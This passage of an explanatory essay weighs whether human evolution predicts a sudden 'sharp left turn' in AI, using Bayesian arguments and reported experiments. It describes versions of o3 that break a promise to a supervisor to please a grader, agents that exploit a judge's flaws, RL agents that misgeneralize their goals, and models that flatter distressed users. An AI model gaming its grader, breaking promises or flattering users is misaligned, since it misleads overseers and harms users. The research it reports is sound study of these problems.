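Even if all five premises about humans are true, they support a forecast about AI only if whatever made them true of humans is also present in AI training. Pope imagines engineers who are warned that their cars may explode, because cars from an earlier firm, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers find that insane space clowns ran EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid this fault by not using landmines. Their fuel tanks might still catch fire, but EVO-Inc.'s record doesn't help them estimate how likely that is.

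Mowshowitz argues that if a company that dominated the car market had really fitted the landmines, that would still be a reason to trust companies less to notice obvious dangers. He and Pope disagree about how much two cases must have in common before one is evidence about the other.

### If the leap was bound to happen

In his reply to Mowshowitz, Pope put the dispute in terms of probability. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning systems makes ability leap ahead suddenly, in AI as well as in humans, and let $L$ be the human leap. Bayes' rule gives the probability of $G$ for someone who has learned that the leap happened:

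$$P(G \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(L \mid G)\,P(G) + P(L \mid \neg G)\,P(\neg G)}$$

As Pope reads him, Soares treats the human leap as almost certain if there is a general cause ($G$) and almost impossible if there isn't. The leap would then be very strong evidence for $G$. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain with or without $G$, because nearly everything an individual learned was lost at death until culture began to preserve it. If so, the leap is hardly evidence for $G$.

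The numbers in this table are only an illustration. They are for someone who initially gives a 0.3 probability to there being a general cause, and who considers the leap certain if there is such a cause.

| Chance of the human leap without a general cause | Probability of a general cause, given the leap |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.30 |

In the second row, for example, the calculation is $0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7) \approx 0.81$. In the last row, the person's probability doesn't change.

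Mowshowitz objects that people cite evolution because the causes of the leap weren't obvious until they looked at what happened. His objection suggests a figure well below 1 in the left-hand column. But finding the cause afterwards can cancel the effect of the surprise. For example, a wet lawn suggests that it rained, but it is no longer a reason to think so once you notice a sprinkler that would have soaked the lawn anyway.

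Pope thinks he has found a specific mechanism that explains the human leap without a general cause. Kulveit's doubts about the history of culture matter here because they concern whether that mechanism was enough. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that the mechanism guaranteed the leap, and that if it didn't, the leap had a 0.1 chance of happening without a general cause. For this person, the probability of the leap without a general cause is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$, and the probability of a general cause rises from 0.3 to 0.40. Human history is then weak evidence for a general cause.

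### A slow civilization that wanted fitness

Mowshowitz also imagines a history in which civilization took millions of years to get this far, through steady gains, and people consciously pursued their genetic fitness for most of that time. He thinks people in that world would be crazy not to expect something different from AI than we do. So our actual history must also be evidence about AI.

The inference is valid. A person's probability before looking must equal the average of the probabilities they would have after each possible finding, weighted by how likely each finding is:

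$$P(G) = P(G \mid L)\,P(L) + P(G \mid \neg L)\,P(\neg L)$$

If a slow history would lower the probability of a general cause, then the leap must raise it, but the increase can be tiny. Suppose the probability of a general cause starts at 0.300, and the leap was certain with a general cause and had a 0.99 chance without one. A slow history would then have ruled out a general cause, while the leap raises its probability only to 0.302.

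Pope's answer fits this pattern. He calls the slow world nearly impossible and says it would contradict almost all his models of how learning systems gain ability. Mowshowitz finds it easy to imagine. He suggests that its people might honour whoever leaves the most descendants, and that this might be why their technology advanced so slowly. A commenter replied that being able to write a novel about such a world doesn't make it plausible.

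Mowshowitz's world also differs from ours in two respects, since its people gained ability slowly and wanted fitness. Each difference needs its own calculation.

### The same sum for values

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that learners generally end up with goals other than the ones their training favoured. Human motives have diverged from fitness, and how strongly this supports $H$ depends mainly on how likely the divergence would have been if $H$ were false.

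Pope thinks modern people were very likely to end up behaving differently from foragers. He imagines that AI agents trained with rewards simply do what they were trained to do. He doesn't quite believe this, but he thinks it is closer to the truth than most people on LessWrong do. It would be good news for AI, but if the same rule held for humans, modern people would still behave very differently from foragers, because each brain learns from its own surroundings and its rewards never referred to fitness. Pope would therefore expect human behavior to diverge even if AI training worked well.

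A person can accept this reasoning for values and reject it for ability, or the other way round. The next table again uses invented figures, for two people who both start at 0.3 for each kind of general cause. The first thinks nobody understands the leap, but is nearly sure that selection could not have made people want fitness when they had no concept of it. The second accepts Pope's account of the leap, but thinks selection could easily have produced people devoted to having descendants.

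| | Chance without a general cause | Probability of a general cause afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First person, leap in ability | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| First person, divergence of values | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Second person, leap in ability | 1 | 0.30 |
| Second person, divergence of values | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The persistence of human drives is weak evidence about language models. People learned about genetic fitness so late that it would have been surprising if they had dropped their existing drives in favor of it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that language models, by contrast, must understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from the start, because their early training is on human writing. A model can understand honesty without caring about it, but having the concept early makes it more likely that the concept will shape the model's motives.

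### What a single case can establish

The reach premise depends less on these estimates, because one example proves that something is possible, even if nobody knows why it happened. People flew to the Moon although selection had never favoured spaceflight, so a learner can go far beyond what its outer loop rewarded. Some people understand genetic fitness and don't want it, so an outer loop can also produce a learner that knows what it was selected for and doesn't care about it.

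One case is weak evidence of how often sharp left turns happen. Suppose some unknown share of all training processes lead to a sharp left turn, every share from 0 to 1 was equally likely in advance, and natural selection was a random draw from these processes. Given that this one draw led to a sharp left turn, the best estimate of the share is two thirds, but there is a 90% probability that it lies anywhere between 0.22 and 0.97. Pope would add that natural selection and AI training don't belong in the same set of processes.

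Humans are also not a randomly chosen example. Only a species with language and some leisure can debate its own evolution, so anyone who asks whether their species went beyond foraging will probably find that it did. This bias affects the speed premise less, because the people of Mowshowitz's slow civilization could also have asked how fast they had advanced.

Natural selection also did nothing to stop human drives from failing in new conditions. One participant in a debate about the comparison therefore likened natural selection to an AI project that makes no effort to prevent such failures. On this view, human evolution shows that the problem exists but gives little evidence of how hard it is to solve.

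### Breeding for good behaviour

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape AI deliberately. If someone had been breeding humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would probably have both traits across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans managed the breeding carefully, he thinks it might not break down until humans were far beyond their present abilities.

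The philosopher William MacAskill raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Natural selection wasn't really aiming to produce creatures that would keep maximizing fitness in unfamiliar environments, but developers want their AIs to behave well in unfamiliar situations. Developers can watch an AI in a huge variety of settings, including ones designed to provoke bad behaviour. They can also partly inspect a particular mind and adjust it throughout training, whereas selection could only act on random variation in genomes. And they can train against a general desire to multiply or gain power, which selection strongly favoured.

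A 2026 essay on breeding and gradient descent uses dogs as its example. Over some ten thousand years beside humans, dogs have developed strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay argues that gradient descent should do better still. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. A dog's genome also doesn't represent what people want from dogs, but a language model can list such traits when asked, and training can connect its concepts of them to its behavior. For example, models trained to support distressed users often recognize an irrational belief and gently question it. They sometimes encourage the belief instead, which the essay attributes to developers also rewarding models for pleasing people.

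This objection targets the bridging premise, so it has force even if all five human premises are true. Breeders can choose animals for the trait they want and correct mistakes in the next generation, which weakens what the proxy and asymmetry premises imply about AI. If a learner already understands its trainers' aims, the persistence premise also implies less about AI. Breeders control the pace too, at least until the animals start learning by themselves, and this affects what the speed premise implies.

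The objection doesn't affect the reach premise. Dogs are a poor test of what happens when ability grows, because no breed has become more capable than its breeders. The essay's author admits that superintelligent dogs might replace people with more devoted owners. A commenter makes the related point about new options that nobody can test how a person would behave as emperor of the galaxy, because no one would believe the test was real.

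A MIRI staff member, speaking mainly for himself, offered another reply. Tigers hunt by stealth but can be bright orange because deer and similar prey can hardly tell orange from green. Selection favoured tigers that were hard for their prey to see, so their colour was free to vary in ways the prey couldn't detect. He thinks trained AIs will likewise have odd features wherever nobody knows to look, just as pugs and bulldogs have breathing problems their breeders didn't want. A critic answered that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns that fit their data, so a strange result isn't likely just because many are possible. The critic argued that the outcome depends on whether the simplest pattern that fits the data is the one developers want.

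Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, thinks MacAskill misread the purpose of the comparison with evolution. In Gillen's reading, Yudkowsky and Soares use it, together with examples from AI, to show that the link between what a training run rewards and what the learner comes to want is complicated and poorly understood. That is enough to conclude that alignment isn't trivial. To conclude that it is unrealistically difficult, they add that some of the complications are hard to spot and some are hard to repair. Some appear only after an AI has learned a great deal, has reflected on itself and changed, or has built other AIs. MacAskill's list describes people inspecting results and making adjustments, so Gillen thinks it bears on these further premises and not on the comparison.

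Another reader objected that hardly anyone would think the book was discussing a single training run without human supervision. Whichever reading is correct, Gillen defends the comparison by using human evolution to support only the modest conclusion. Most of the support for the stronger one has to come from elsewhere. The late arrival of contraception illustrates how a complication can stay hidden until a learner has discovered a great deal, but it can't show that people looking for such a complication would miss it.

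### The coin, the keys and the grader

Researchers don't need to argue from humans when they can find the same mechanism in AI. The coin-collecting agent from 2021 is an early example of an AI that kept its skill but lost its goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues built the agents with feedforward networks, which choose each move from what is on the screen and have no memory of earlier moves. The agents therefore had no fast inner loop and no culture.

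Another of their experiments is closer to the taste for sugar. An agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and valuable, as sugar was on the savannah. When the researchers then supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent still usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

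Langosco and colleagues compare such proxies to the human desire for food and love. But they also found a remedy that had no counterpart in natural selection. Agents trained with the coin placed at random in just 2% of levels were much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a similar result, in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of a level later found it anywhere in the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin in the new levels without any reward information there.

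More varied training may not work on a system that understands how people are judging it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It tested how far each version's behaviour depended on what it believed would be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

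Researchers took two copies of the same version of a model and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The last column of the table compares the odds of breaking the promise under the two beliefs.

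| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on other models that they had trained to please a known party. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. In o3, average sensitivity to the grader across 14 coding tests rose during training, while sensitivity to other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. The effect varied from test to test. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both copies of the earlier version broke fewer promises after reading them than before.

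People drifted away from what selection favoured, even after they understood it, whereas the later o3 moved toward what it believed its training rewarded. Its nearest human equivalent would be someone who studied genetics and then broke promises to leave more copies of their genes. If the grader's approval corresponds to fitness, the persistence premise fits o3 badly.

It is still a failure of alignment, because the developers wanted something other than the grader's approval. Human evolution has no equivalent of the developers, outside Byrnes's story about Ev, so nobody could have learned from the human case about the gap between what developers want and what graders reward. o3 probably differs from humans partly because graders kept scoring it after it could reason about graders, whereas selection built human drives before anyone could reason about genes.

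The difference also affects the remedy. An agent that only runs to the right loses its reward when the coin is moved, which exposes the problem. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward earns full reward wherever the coin is, so Højmark and colleagues doubt that varied training alone would remove this habit.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

The speed premise would carry over to AI most directly if a system learned a great deal while its weights stayed the same, since gradient descent would have no chance to correct it. Krakovna and colleagues imagined an AI that writes documents to itself. In 2023, a critic of Pope doubted that language models could learn much without changes to their weights. The critic argued that a model that proved a theorem would lose it once its context (the text it can consider at one time) filled up, and that further training would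 only make the model better at deriving the theorem again. Others replied that models can use a new fact while it is in their context, and that developers can save it for later.

AI systems now learn in this way for days at a time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designs an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. The first model can also keep notes. A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on one specialized processor or when 120 hours have passed. The model keeps what it learns during the run in its context and notes, not in its weights.

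They compared each model with the best attempt by a human expert on the same problem. If $C(s)$ is the computing time that a researcher's experiments need to reach a score $s$, the model's advantage is

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, then $M = 2$. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model tested, averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts.

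The trend looks very different depending on what one measures.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, 2023 to December 2025 | 14 months | 1.8 times |
| Efficiency, since December 2025 | 3 months | 16 times |
| Quality of final result, whole period | 14.6 months | 1.8 times |

Efficiency has turned upward as sharply as anything in Soares's flight records, with models reaching a given score much more quickly than before. But the best scores in the same experiments have kept improving at the old rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, which much research lacks.

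Other measurements show rapid but uneven progress. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October the company's AI agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing code for running models. People remained central to the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a harder test, in which six somewhat older models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made more than 20 times faster. The two best managed improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and many of the models' ideas weren't very original.

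### Pope's two routes to fast progress

In 2023, Pope described two ways sudden progress in AI could happen. AIs might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do, or they might seek out and refine their own training data. He expected either to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to experiment on beforehand.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results are evidence for the first route. That route is less like the human leap than it may seem, because in humans the inner loop sped up while the outer loop, natural selection, stayed slow. When AIs improve AI research, they also improve training, so the outer loop speeds up too. Gradient descent can therefore keep up, although the people who supervise the process may fall behind.

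Pope also thinks alignment methods would mostly survive this kind of progress. He paired eight of them with eleven recent advances in capability and expected no disastrous interference in any of the 88 pairs, though he wanted researchers to measure this. Mowshowitz replied that experiments on today's systems can't settle the matter, because the worry is that the methods will fail once systems become much more capable. He also thinks AIs that improve AI research are doing something very similar to what people do when they work out how to teach others.

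The second route worries Pope more, because a model takes its values largely from its data. He describes a cycle in which developers sample many outputs from a model, keep the ones that a separate judge scores highly, train a new model on them and repeat. The cycle raises ability as long as the judge's scores reflect real quality, but in most fields they eventually stop doing so. Mowshowitz fears that each new model will also learn to exploit the judge's flaws, and a model that breaks promises to please its grader is an example.

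Pope notes that chess and mathematics are exceptions because a judge in those fields can be almost infallible. The rules of chess determine who won, and a proof-checking program can determine whether a proof is valid.

### Mathematics and open-ended learning

In early 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models did little if any open-ended learning. Mathematics has since become the best test of that judgement.

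In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to computer programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found two results that were not in the models' training data. One is a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. The other is a way to fit 593 equal spheres around a central one in 11-dimensional space, all of them touching it, when the previous record was 592.

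Teams of AI agents could also build on each other's work. If dozens of agents worked on one long proof and a program checked each step, any agent could use every step that had passed. This would be a small, fast version of cultural accumulation that wouldn't require updating any model's weights.

Byrnes's judgement is therefore out of date for mathematics, where AIs now generate ideas, select among them and build on the ones that survive. Unlike the mathematicians in his locked building, these AIs have a program that tests every attempt, much as the rules of chess determined when AlphaZero had won. The test doesn't show which problems are worth attempting, so choosing one still takes some of what Byrnes calls discernment.

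Judgement matters more in fields without an automatic test. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of judgement about AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the preferred choice about 77% of the time, so even specialists often differ over which idea is more promising. An AI with poor judgement could still make progress if experiments were quick and their results were clear. It would struggle to pick the ideas worth building on where experiments are slow or their results ambiguous, as is often the case in alignment research.
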